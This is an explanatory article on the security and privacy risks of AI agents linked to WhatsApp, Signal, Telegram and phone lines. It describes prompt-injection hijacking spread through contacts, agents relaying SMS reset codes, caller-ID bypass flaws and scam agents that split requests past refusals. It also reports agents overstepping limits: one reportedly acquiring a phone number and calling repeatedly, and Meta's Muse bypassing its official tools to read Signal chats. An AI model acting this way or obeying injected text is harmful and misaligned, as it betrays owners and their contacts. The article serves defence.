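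Zenity's researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the browsers they had tested and needed a good deal of preparation to get past its safeguards. Atlas used WhatsApp as its user would have, so the researchers did not need to exploit a flaw in the app or break its encryption.

They reported the attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report on 17 February. Zenity Labs wrote that there was no patch, because the whole purpose of such a browser is to read web pages and act on them. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the findings as unpatched. But The Indian Express quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue. The spokesperson added that OpenAI would retire Atlas on 9 August and that its protections extended to the browser functions of the new ChatGPT app.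 Neither side published a test of whether the attacks still worked after the update.

A message from a hijacked account arrives under a name the recipient knows. According to The Indian Express, the messages in Zenity's test asked the contacts to sign up for the newsletter too. Someone who gets this from a friend may well agree, and might tell their own agent to do it. The attack could then repeat with that person's contacts. It would keep growing if each hijacked account led, on average, to more than one other, which for people with 200 contacts each means more than one successful hijacking per 200 messages. Zenity Labs did not report hijacking a second person's agent this way, so it is unknown how far such an attack would spread.

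If the owner has approved the friend for direct messages, the attack also gets past the gateway. The attacker's text then arrives as a direct request from a permitted sender, without the owner having to forward it or ask for a summary.

Hostile text can also spread without a hijacked account. Imperva describes viral content that people share thousands of times, any copy of which could reach an agent. McCauley and colleagues make a similar argument about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one popular post could reach a very large number of them. Both scenarios are plausible, but neither team tested one.

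### How well current models resist

All of these attacks depend on a model following instructions it should have ignored. Developers have made this much less common in 2026, at least in their own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for its own models and several competitors' models on a widely used benchmark for indirect prompt injection, run by the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures below. Each is an attack success rate, the probability that at least one of up to 15 attempts got the agent to do what the attacker wanted.

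| Model | Developer | Attack success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it covered. Anthropic also cautioned that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

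Anthropic chose which results to publish, and its own models did best. However, the benchmark comes from Gray Swan, an outside firm with ties to several laboratories. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who describe one of Gray Swan's public attack competitions, include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Gray Swan has held such competitions repeatedly since late 2025, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection. Participants attack agents that are coding, operating a computer or using tools, and try to make them leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make unwanted payments.

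OpenAI has published its own results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05% of the time. Instructions hidden in content that an agent processes succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These indirect rates are the relevant ones for group chats and forwarded contacts. OpenAI's averages are not comparable with the table because the attacks were different.

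*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October that covers models from several developers, reports worse results. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time when judged by another language model and 15.4% when judged by fixed rules. These averages include older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so they are a poor guide to the best current ones. They are still relevant to OpenClaw owners, who may prefer a cheap model or one that runs on their own computer. OpenClaw's documentation warns that smaller and heavily compressed models are at greater risk, according to VPN Central.

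The injected text also made agents worse at the user's task. In the *INFUSE* tests, the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed fell from 77.5% to 62.6%, as judged by the language model.

A model's resistance to such attacks can vary widely between settings. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests, summarised by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts to redirect Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

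Safeguards made a bigger difference in Anthropic's browser agent. With Claude Opus 4.8, they reduced the success rate of attacks from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt, as VentureBeat reported from the May 2026 system card. With Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But someone who runs Opus 5 through OpenClaw is using the same model in a different program, and cannot assume that it has the browser agent's safeguards.

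None of these figures specifically measure attacks through WhatsApp contacts or Telegram messages, and results for one kind of input may not hold for another. Imperva found that Gemini ignored instructions in an image but followed them in a contact name.

Test results can also be a poor guide to a model's everyday behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice a suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

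### Why a low rate may not be enough

At a rate of 0.2%, one attack in 500 succeeds. Whether this is low enough depends on how many attacks the agent encounters. An agent that follows several busy groups and an inbox might read 50,000 messages a year, or about 137 a day. If one in 100 contained an attack as good as those in Gray Swan's benchmark, the agent would encounter 500 attacks a year.

If each attack succeeds with a probability of 0.002, it fails with a probability of 0.998. If the attacks are also independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of the others, the probability that all 500 fail is 0.998 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.37. The probability of at least one success is the rest:

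1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 0.63

The owner would therefore have a 63% chance of at least one successful attack within a year, even with the most resistant model in the table. This result depends heavily on the assumed share of hostile messages. If only one message in 10,000 contained an attack, the owner would face five attacks a year, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 1%. A private assistant that reads its owner's chats with a few friends is probably closer to this second case. An agent with a published address, or one that reads a large public group, could face more attacks than in the first case.

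Treating attacks as independent is also a simplification, and it can distort the estimate considerably. In Gray Swan's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. A likely reason for the gap is that the model is vulnerable in some situations and robust in others, where repeated attempts achieve little. The estimate of 63% for 500 attacks in the example above is therefore probably too high if most of those attacks resemble each other.

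Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more dangerous. In June 2026, Willison (2026) discussed an open challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. He thought the training of recent models was making such attacks much harder. He still advised against using an agent wherever a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

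Thousands of agents with different owners may run on the same model, with the same gateway and default settings. An attacker who finds a message that works on one of them can send it to the others, and it will probably work on many before the developers can respond.

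## What a phone number lets an agent do, and lets others do to it

An owner who rents a phone number for an agent can talk to it from any phone, and the agent can call people who don't use any of the owner's messaging apps. Strangers can also call the agent, and the gateway has little more than the caller's number to identify them.

### An incoming call

Suppose Marta, whose agent keeps track of her appointments, calls it from the car to ask when she is meeting Tom. She has rented a number from Twilio and installed OpenClaw's *Voice call plugin*, which runs inside the gateway. She has also turned on incoming calls, which OpenClaw rejects by default.

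Twilio receives the call and sends her gateway a webhook, a web request announcing it. The address that receives webhooks has to be open to the public internet, so strangers can send requests to it too. Twilio therefore signs its requests, and the gateway checks each signature to confirm that Twilio sent the request and nobody altered it. According to OpenClaw's *Voice call security and interfaces*, if someone records a valid request and sends it again, the gateway recognises the copy and takes no action on it.

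The gateway then compares Marta's number with its list of permitted callers and plays a greeting. In the classic mode, a speech-to-text service transcribes her question, and a 0.8-second pause counts as the end of it. The model reads the transcript, looks up the appointment with a tool and writes an answer, which a text-to-speech service reads aloud. The gateway ends the call after five minutes unless Marta has changed the limit.

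A newer realtime mode uses a single speech model, such as Google's Gemini Live, that listens and talks without these separate steps. It can handle small talk by itself. When a question needs Marta's files or other tools, the speech model passes it to her regular agent through a "consult" tool and speaks the reply.

### What a caller can make the agent do

The mode also determines which tools a caller can reach. In classic mode, according to OpenClaw's *Voice call configuration*, the agent applies its usual tool policy to calls. If Marta lets it run shell commands without her approval, anyone who gets through on the phone can ask it to run one.

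OpenClaw's *Voice call realtime and streaming* describes three tool-access settings for realtime calls. The "owner" setting gives the consulted agent its normal tools, while "safe-read-only" lets it read files, search its memory, search the web and open web pages. The "none" setting removes the consult tool, so the speech model can do little except talk and hang up unless the owner has added other tools.

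That middle setting stops a caller from deleting a file, but the agent can still read one aloud. It might also leak data by opening a web address that contains the data, much as the link previews did in PromptArmor's test. "None" is a better choice for a number that strangers can call, though the agent then can't look up an appointment.

OpenClaw also keeps one conversation per phone number by default, so that regular callers don't have to start over. Someone who fakes Tom's number would reach an agent that has Tom's earlier calls in its context. An owner can set it to start a new conversation for every call, which the developers recommend for reception and booking lines.

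### An outgoing call

Marta can also ask the agent to book a table. The model calls the voice-call tool with the restaurant's number and an opening sentence, and the gateway has Twilio place the call. In "notify" mode, the agent speaks a message and hangs up. In "conversation" mode, it listens to the reply and continues the conversation through the same loop it uses for incoming calls. The agent can also send keypad tones to get through a recorded menu.

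Whatever the other person on the call says becomes text that the model reads while working for Marta. A hostile person could try to give the agent new instructions, either live or through a recorded voicemail greeting. The attacks in the previous section all used written text, so they don't show how well models resist spoken instructions. An agent that only delivers a message avoids the problem because it doesn't need to listen.

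An agent with a command line might set up its own phone connection. NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling* reports that in January 2026 Alex Finn, who runs an AI content company called Creator Buddy, wrote that his agent, Henry, had done this overnight. Finn said Henry had obtained a Twilio number, connected itself to OpenAI's voice service, called him after he woke up, and then kept calling.

Finn also posted a video in which he talks to Henry by phone and has it open YouTube on his computer. The video is good evidence that the connection worked, but it doesn't show who set it up or what Finn had asked for beforehand. The agent would have needed a Twilio account, a way to pay and a key for the voice service. One sceptical reply described the result as automation with permissions that Finn had granted. Finn's story remains unverified, but it is technically plausible for an agent that can already use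 a browser and has access to its owner's accounts.

### Why caller ID proves little

An attacker who knows Marta's number could make a call appear to come from it. Faking a caller's number, known as spoofing, also has legitimate uses, such as letting a doctor who calls from a personal phone show the practice's number. OpenClaw's *Voice call TTS and inbound calls* describes the list of permitted callers as a "low-assurance caller-ID screen". Twilio's signature proves only that Twilio sent the request, so it can't confirm that the caller owns the number.

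Callers could get past early versions of the plugin without faking an approved number exactly. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw has an inbound allowlist policy bypass in voice-call extension* (2026), the gateway accepted callers who withheld their number. It also compared only the final digits, so if the list contained +1 555 000 1234, a call from +999 1 555 000 1234 got through. The flaw let strangers reach the agent and its tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-28446* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.2.

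Other flaws let attackers fake the call itself. If an owner used the provider Telnyx and hadn't stored its public key, the gateway accepted any web request as a genuine message from Telnyx, according to Miggo's *CVE-2026-26319*. An attacker could presumably have invented both the caller's number and the words spoken, without making a call. OpenClaw now requires the key. It also fixed two other flaws. Miggo describes one that affected some gateways behind a proxy, and OSV's *CVE-2026-29606* (2026) records one in an optional setting for a tunnelling service.

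### What call authentication establishes

The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), requires most phone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards against spoofing. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digitally signed statement with the caller's number and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to block or label the call.

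| Grade | Does the company know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No, as with many calls from abroad | No |

The grade is the company's own claim, and some companies make it carelessly or dishonestly. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The FCC also cites an industry figure that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. A bankers' association analyzed 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. An A on a spoofed call is always wrong, but a B isn't necessarily, because a company that gives a B doesn't vouch for the number.

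The standards also work only on internet-based phone networks. Public Interest Network (2025), a US advocacy group, found that only 44% of phone companies had fully installed the required software, down from 47% a year before. That figure counts companies of all sizes equally, so it doesn't measure the share of calls without protection. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter rules for awarding grades and fewer exemptions.

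Even a correct A is little evidence of who is speaking. The FCC acknowledged in October 2025 that call authentication often doesn't show people who is calling. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) points out that callers can rent numbers temporarily, so a scammer can have a valid right to the number on the display. Someone who picks up Marta's unlocked phone will also call from her real number.

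The grade helps an agent only if the gateway uses it, and OpenClaw's documented check compares only the number. Text messages have no grade, because the FCC has declined to require authentication for them. An owner who texts orders to the agent is relying on a sender's number that STIR/SHAKEN doesn't check.

### Adding a PIN or a return call

Requiring a spoken PIN as well as the right number would stop a stranger who had only faked Marta's number. OpenClaw's documented policies for incoming calls don't include a PIN, so she would have to put it in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to enforce it. As with the Discord IDs in *Agents of Chaos*, it would be safer for ordinary software to check the PIN before the model receives anything else.

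The PIN also needs a limit on guesses. If an attacker can make 100 calls and try three different four-digit PINs on each, the chance of finding the right one is 300 in 10,000, or 3%. With six digits it is 0.03%. People nearby can overhear a spoken PIN, and the gateway may save it in the call transcript, where anyone with access to the computer can read it.

For a risky request, the agent could instead hang up and call Marta on the number it has saved for her. Faking a caller ID changes what the display shows but doesn't redirect calls, so the return call would reach Marta and not the impostor. This fails if the attacker has her phone or has persuaded her mobile operator to move her number to another SIM card. Marta also has to take a second call, which is a minor inconvenience before a payment but would be annoying before every calendar question.

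### A number is also a key to accounts

Many online services text a code to a customer's phone to confirm a login or reset a password. Anyone who can read those texts can use the codes. An agent may be able to read its owner's texts, for example through notifications on a paired phone or the Messages app on a Mac that receives texts forwarded from an iPhone.

Suppose an attacker has hijacked such an agent with a prompt injection. The attacker goes to the website of a shop where Marta has an account, enters her email address and asks to reset the password. The shop texts Marta a code, and the agent reads it and sends it to the attacker, who then sets a new password. If the shop also requires a link sent by email, that second check adds little when the same agent can read her inbox.

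Codes usually expire within minutes, so the attacker needs the agent to react quickly. An instruction that sits in a group chat until Marta asks for a summary is of little use, and a task that runs every half hour helps only if the timing happens to be right. But in HiddenLayer's demonstration, the attackers could run their own script on the owner's computer, and a script can watch for new texts constantly.

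Messengers are an obvious target because Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram all identify an account by its phone number. The attacker installs the app, enters Marta's number and waits for the agent to pass on the code. If nothing else protects the account, the consequences differ by app:

- On Signal and WhatsApp, the attacker takes over the number and receives new messages in Marta's name. Her old conversations don't come with it, since they are on her phone or in a backup. Her contacts may see a notice that her security code has changed.
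- On Telegram, the attacker also gets the history of her ordinary chats, which Telegram stores on its servers. Telegram often sends the code to devices that are already logged in instead of texting it, so an agent with a full login to her account can read it there.

Each app offers protection against this. Signal's registration lock requires the owner's PIN before anyone can register the number again. WhatsApp calls its PIN two-step verification, and Telegram uses the same name for an additional password. With these turned on, the texted code is no longer enough. They don't help if the agent can also find the PIN or password, for example in the notes or password store of a Mac it controls. They also don't stop someone from using a session that is already open, which is a separate problem with agents linked to private accounts.

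For other services, the owner can often replace texted codes with an authenticator app, which calculates a new code about every 30 seconds from a secret it shares with the service. The code doesn't travel over the phone network, so an agent that reads texts never sees it. An agent that can view the phone's screen or open a password manager containing the secret might still obtain the code. A fake login page can also trick the owner into typing it in. Passkeys prevent that by tying the login to the genuine website.

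The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view of texted codes. Its current authentication guidance, SP 800-63B-4 (2025), still allows codes sent by text or phone call but classes them as "restricted". An organisation that uses them has to explain the risk to its users, offer at least one unrestricted alternative and plan for when it can no longer use them. The guidance is for US government services, so a shop or messaging app doesn't have to follow it.

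The agent's rented number can also give access to accounts if the owner uses it to open a Signal account or sign up for services. Anyone who steals the Twilio credentials from the gateway can then receive the verification codes sent to that number. If the owner stops paying and the provider rents the number to someone else, the new customer might receive them too. An owner can avoid most of this risk by never using the agent's number to recover an important account.

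### Scams by voice agents

The people an agent calls have not agreed to any of its settings. Americans received 4.2 billion automated calls in April 2026, or about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Many were legal, such as reminders of medical appointments. But reported losses to impersonation scams exceeded $3.5 billion in 2025, and the scammers most often made contact by automated text.

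Most automated calls play a recording, but a voice agent can answer questions and adapt its story, which used to require a person on the line. In an early demonstration in 2024, Fang, Bowman and Kang used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build agents that completed 36% of the scams they attempted, at an average cost of about $0.75 per success. The researchers played the victims themselves and went along with the scams, so the result showed that an agent could carry out the steps, such as logging in to a bank's website with the victim's code, but not that it could win a stranger's trust.

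Figueiredo and colleagues tested persuasion in a controlled experiment with 240 people, using ViKing, a system that combines a language model with synthetic speech and a phone line. About half the participants disclosed sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had warned about phone scams. This is better evidence about persuasion, though participants in an experiment have less to lose than people talking about their own bank account. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites the experiment as proof that automated phone scams are technically feasible and scalable, but notes that such work has not examined how people judge whether a voice is genuine. ViKing also dates from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to what current speech models can do.

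The commercial models behind these agents should refuse to run a scam. Badhe's *ScamAgents* (2025) presents an agent that gets around such refusals by splitting the scam into smaller requests and remembering the conversation across them. A request for a polite greeting from a bank employee looks harmless on its own, as does a question about a recent payment, so a model that judges each request separately may approve them all.

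The price of a call is unlikely to deter anyone. A third-party calling add-on for OpenClaw, ClawHub's *Openclaw Voice Gpt Realtime*, costs about $0.31 a minute by its developer's estimate, nearly all of it for the speech model. At that rate, a five-minute call costs $1.55. If half of such calls succeeded, as in the ViKing experiment, each success would cost a scammer about $3. If only one in 100 did, each success would cost $155, which is still worthwhile for someone trying to empty a bank account. The true cost would probably be lower, since people who don't believe the caller tend to hang up early. The add-on includes instructions against deceptive identities, but a scammer can use different software.

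An ordinary owner's agent can cause harm on a smaller scale. If hijacked, it can call the owner's contacts from a number they may already know and claim to be calling for the owner. A badly worded task could make it redial a closed restaurant all evening. OpenClaw limits the damage by allowing only one outgoing call at a time and ending each after five minutes, but neither setting stops the agent from redialling.

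The owner can also lose money directly. An attacker who controls a premium-rate number, where part of the charge goes to the person called, could make a hijacked agent call it repeatedly. At an assumed $2 a minute, constant calling would cost $120 an hour. OpenClaw's documented call settings don't include a list of permitted destinations, so it is better to restrict calls through the phone provider account. Twilio, for example, lets customers block calls to countries they never need to reach.

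### The law on AI-voiced calls

US law treats a synthetic voice much like a recording. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC ruled in February 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices. The Congressional Research Service explains that callers need the recipient's prior consent to make a non-emergency call of this kind to a mobile phone, and that the consent must be in writing if the call contains advertising. The rules for landlines are looser, especially for non-sales calls.

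These rules were written with mass calling in mind, but their wording applies however many calls someone makes. Marta's agent can probably ring a restaurant's landline to book a table. If it rings a plumber's mobile, she may need the plumber's consent first, and a person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500. Faking the caller's number is a separate offence if the aim is to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

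No general federal rule yet requires an AI caller to disclose that it is an AI. A bill before Congress, H.R. 1027, would require this for automated calls that imitate a human. The European Union already has a broader rule in its AI Act, which requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people are informed they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This rule applies whether or not the call is selling anything.

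Enforcement is difficult because many illegal calls come from abroad and many callers never pay their fines. The Department of Justice actively pursued collection in two of nine robocall cases that the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023.

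## Private chats and account keys stored with the agent

Phone companies can technically listen to ordinary calls and read ordinary texts. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages so that even the company running the service can't read them. An agent connected to either kind of account can read the chats it has access to, and its gateway holds the account's keys.

### Where the encryption ends

Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone encrypts each message so that only the recipients' devices can decrypt it. Someone who taps the network or breaks into the service's servers can't read it. The protection ends on the recipient's device, which has to decrypt the message to display it.

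When an owner links signal-cli to a Signal account, Signal treats the program as another of the owner's devices, and senders' phones encrypt messages for it too. The gateway can therefore read the messages without breaking the encryption. If the model runs on a company's servers, the gateway sends the text there over a second encrypted connection. The provider decrypts it on arrival because the model can't process encrypted text.

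Suppose Marta has a Signal group with Tom and their accountant, Elif, and has set its messages to disappear after a day. She has linked her agent to her own Signal account and allowed it in the group. Elif writes that she is going into hospital on Monday. When Marta then asks the agent to find a time for the three of them to meet, the gateway sends the model provider her request and the group's recent messages, including Elif's. The agent also notes in its memory file that Elif will be in hospital.

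Once the day is over, Signal deletes Elif's message from the three phones. But the text remains in the gateway's transcript and the note in the memory file, and the provider may have a copy too. Signal's timer doesn't affect any of these, and Elif can't see that they exist.

How long a provider keeps such text depends on the product and its settings. By default, Google indefinitely stored messages that people sent through its Gemini assistant, allowed staff to review them and used them for training, according to the digital rights group EFF. If users turned this off, Google still kept the messages for 72 hours.

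Telegram encrypts ordinary chats, including every chat with a bot, between the user's device and its own servers. It stores them there in a form it can technically read. Only Telegram's optional secret chats use end-to-end encryption, and bots can't take part in those.

Signal's stronger encryption therefore brings less benefit than it seems to for someone who only wants to give an agent orders, since the model provider usually gets the text anyway. The agent's access to other chats matters more. An agent linked to a personal Signal account receives messages that friends meant only for the owner. Giving the agent a separate Signal number avoids this and keeps the orders off Telegram's servers.

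### The other people in the chat

Elif didn't choose Marta's agent or its model provider, and turning off every AI feature on her own phone doesn't change what happens on Marta's. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* similarly notes that Signal's protections against AI assistants don't help if the other person has switched them off.

In *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which supports journalists, treats this mainly as a problem of trust between people. A contact could always take screenshots of a conversation, even one on Signal, and store them with any cloud provider. The foundation believes that AI increases the risk, but that the question is still whether the other person will respect your privacy.

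Disappearing messages have never stopped a recipient who wanted to keep a copy, but a person who takes a screenshot chooses to keep that message. Marta didn't choose to keep the hospital message. She asked for a meeting time, and the gateway copied the message as part of its normal work, so Elif could lose control of the information even if she trusted Marta completely.

Gerke reports in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training its models on data about people other than the user that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. Since late October 2026, X had been using material that users gave the agent for a task, such as pictures and messages, even when it contained information about someone else. X has told the regulator that it has stopped. The regulator is also in contact with a second, unnamed company about the same practice.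 It objected to the training, so an agent may still read another person's message to answer its user.

### Signal's case against agents

Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, has argued since early 2025 that agents undermine secure messaging because of the access they need. At the SXSW conference that March, she gave the example of an agent booking a concert for a group of friends. According to Jennings-Trace's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, the agent needs access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages. Whittaker expected it to read all of these unencrypted and almost certainly send the data to a cloud server.

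Whittaker often compares this access to "root", the permission level that lets a program do anything on a computer. At a United Nations conference in July 2025, she explained that she was using the word loosely, since not every agent has root access. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025) has a transcript of the conversation. An ordinary app such as Signal can't read the calendar or another app's data, and Signal relies on the same separation to protect its messages. An agent built into the operating system can bypass that separation, which Whittaker calls breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between the operating system and the apps.

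The access is also useful to attackers. Whittaker told Nolan that giving agents access to Signal contacts and messages "really nullifies our reason for being" (*Signal's president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet's security*, 2025). In January 2026, she told Bloomberg that encryption "no longer matters" if an attacker can hijack the agent's context window, the text the model is currently working with (*AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says*, 2026). Researchers at Imperva and SafeBreach hijacked assistants in this way, and didn't need to decrypt anything because the assistant was already reading the messages.

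Whittaker and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari set out the fullest version of the argument in *AI Agent, AI Spy* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hacker conference in Germany, in December 2025. They described operating systems as formerly neutral tools that are becoming active observers. Their main example was Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and stores it in a searchable database on the computer. A user can then ask for the restaurant that a friend mentioned last week. The database may also contain Signal messages, because the screenshots capture them after decryption. Signal warned that Recall could keep even disappearing messages indefinitely, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*.

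After heavy criticism, Microsoft delayed Recall, made it optional and put it behind a fingerprint or face check. Tiwari argued in the talk that malware could still extract the database once the user had logged in. Signal had already responded with a setting, on by default in Windows 11, that makes its window appear black in screenshots (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*). The setting uses a Windows feature meant for copy-protected films, because Microsoft offered no proper way for an app to exclude itself from Recall.

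Whittaker's argument about access applies to OpenClaw, because an owner who links it to Signal gives it messages in readable form. Her complaint that Apple, Google and Microsoft impose agents on app developers doesn't cover OpenClaw, since it isn't part of an operating system and people have to install it.

### An agent that read Signal without a connection

In November 2026, Reuters found a case close to the one Whittaker had warned about. Muse, a Meta agent downloaded over ten million times since its September launch, reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal. The employee had not knowingly given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones.

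*Not a-Muse-d!*, the Straits Times article that carried the investigation, describes how Reuters reproduced the access with Signal and the AI Now Institute. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages. On Android, it took them from the notifications. On a Mac, it used permissions designed for people with disabilities to open Signal, take screenshots and extract the text. An iPhone blocked the same requests. In both successful tests, Muse bypassed its official tool for connecting apps.

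Signal is an interested party, and Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute, so neither was a neutral tester. But Meta didn't deny the access. It called the reported problems "isolated incidents" and said Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. The findings did not indicate that Signal's encryption had failed, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*.

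Signal announced new protections on 20 November. On iPhones with iOS 27, it now blocks screenshots by default. On Android, it turns on a similar block when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Users can switch the protection off, and iPhone users can pause it for ten minutes, according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*. While the block is on, users cannot take a screenshot of a joke or an address.

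The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) reports that Whittaker called the measures incomplete. They don't stop an agent from reading notifications or stored files. Signal has no reliable way to block screenshots on Macs and advises people to exclude the app in Siri's settings. A screenshot block also wouldn't affect Marta's agent, because signal-cli receives the messages directly rather than reading them from a screen.

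### What the replies to Signal answer

Meta's main reply is that users choose what to share. It said of its earlier AI features in WhatsApp and Messenger that the assistant couldn't read messages unless someone sent them to it. This is reasonable if the owner understands the choice. Marta is entitled to show an assistant her own messages, but her permission doesn't cover Elif. The Muse employees' surprise also suggests that people can grant access during setup without realising how an agent will use it.

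Whittaker also sees a conflict between consent and the purpose of an agent. In the congress talk, she described an agent that plans a trip from Paris to Berlin. It might make hundreds of requests to the user's bank, calendar and airline account. If it asked permission each time, the user might as well book the trip themselves, but if it asked only once, the user would be agreeing to steps that nobody can predict. An agent could ask only before risky steps such as payments, but reading a message would rarely count as risky, so this compromise does little to protect private chats.

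Another reply is to run the model on the owner's computer. Elif's message then doesn't go to a model provider, which removes one of the copies. The transcript and the memory file remain, and a hijacked agent can still send them out. Recall processed its screenshots on the computer and still created a database that attackers would want. Whittaker answered in the talk that the most capable models are too large for personal devices. Smaller models can handle many simple requests, but OpenClaw's developers warn that they are also easier to manipulate. Running one may therefore give the owner more privacy from the provider but less protection against attackers.

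Confidential computing is meant to let people use a large model without exposing their data to the company that runs it. The provider processes the data in a sealed part of its hardware that its staff are not supposed to be able to see into. Before sending anything, the user's device can check cryptographically which software is running there. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in 2025, uses this approach for features such as summaries of unread messages. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) reports that Apple's new Siri will probably combine Google's Gemini models with Google's Confidential Inference and Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

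If it works as described, confidential computing answers Whittaker's objection that an agent hands private messages to a cloud company. It doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the model in the sealed hardware still reads the attacker's text and can still call tools. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026) explains Signal's objection that the platform companies would still decide which privacy guarantees people get. An OpenClaw owner who uses an ordinary API key gets confidential computing only if the model provider offers it for that service.

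Operating systems can also restrict what an agent reads. In the same week as the Muse report, Apple sharply limited developers' use of the Mac's accessibility tools, which blocked the method Muse had used. It also introduced new permissions that give agents similar abilities with more warnings. IBTimes UK reports that permissions people had already granted stay in effect, so the change may not help those who installed an agent earlier.

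Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give apps a documented way to refuse AI access to their screens, files and notifications. In their talk, Tiwari and Whittaker proposed that sensitive apps be closed to agents by default and that users decide about access one app at a time. They also want companies to disclose what agents read, and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. LeVasseur (2026), in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, generally supports these proposals but doubts that disclosure will achieve much. She expects the disclosures to be far longer than today's privacy policies and of limited help with software whose behaviour is hard to predict.

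A refusal that the operating system enforces would have stopped Muse in Reuters' tests. It would protect Elif only if Marta's phone and computer enforced it too, and it would not stop a program that Marta links to her account as a new device. Signal could try to detect or ban such programs, but some people use one of them, signal-cli, for harmless purposes such as sending themselves alerts from a server.

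In July 2025, Kenneth Cukier of The Economist asked Whittaker whether she objected to agents in principle. She said her concerns were largely about how companies build them. Cukier suggested that agents could leave Signal alone, which Signal's proposed rule would make possible for agents built into phones and computers. In November, Signal said it was "cautiously optimistic" about its talks with some operating system makers.

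### WhatsApp's rules for chatbots

WhatsApp restricts AI assistants for a different reason. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for businesses to exclude companies whose main product there is a general-purpose AI assistant. Meta said these chatbots put a load on its systems that it had not designed the interface to handle. The change took effect on 15 January 2026, and OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew ChatGPT and Copilot from WhatsApp. An airline can still use a language model to answer its customers, because the assistant isn't the product it sells.

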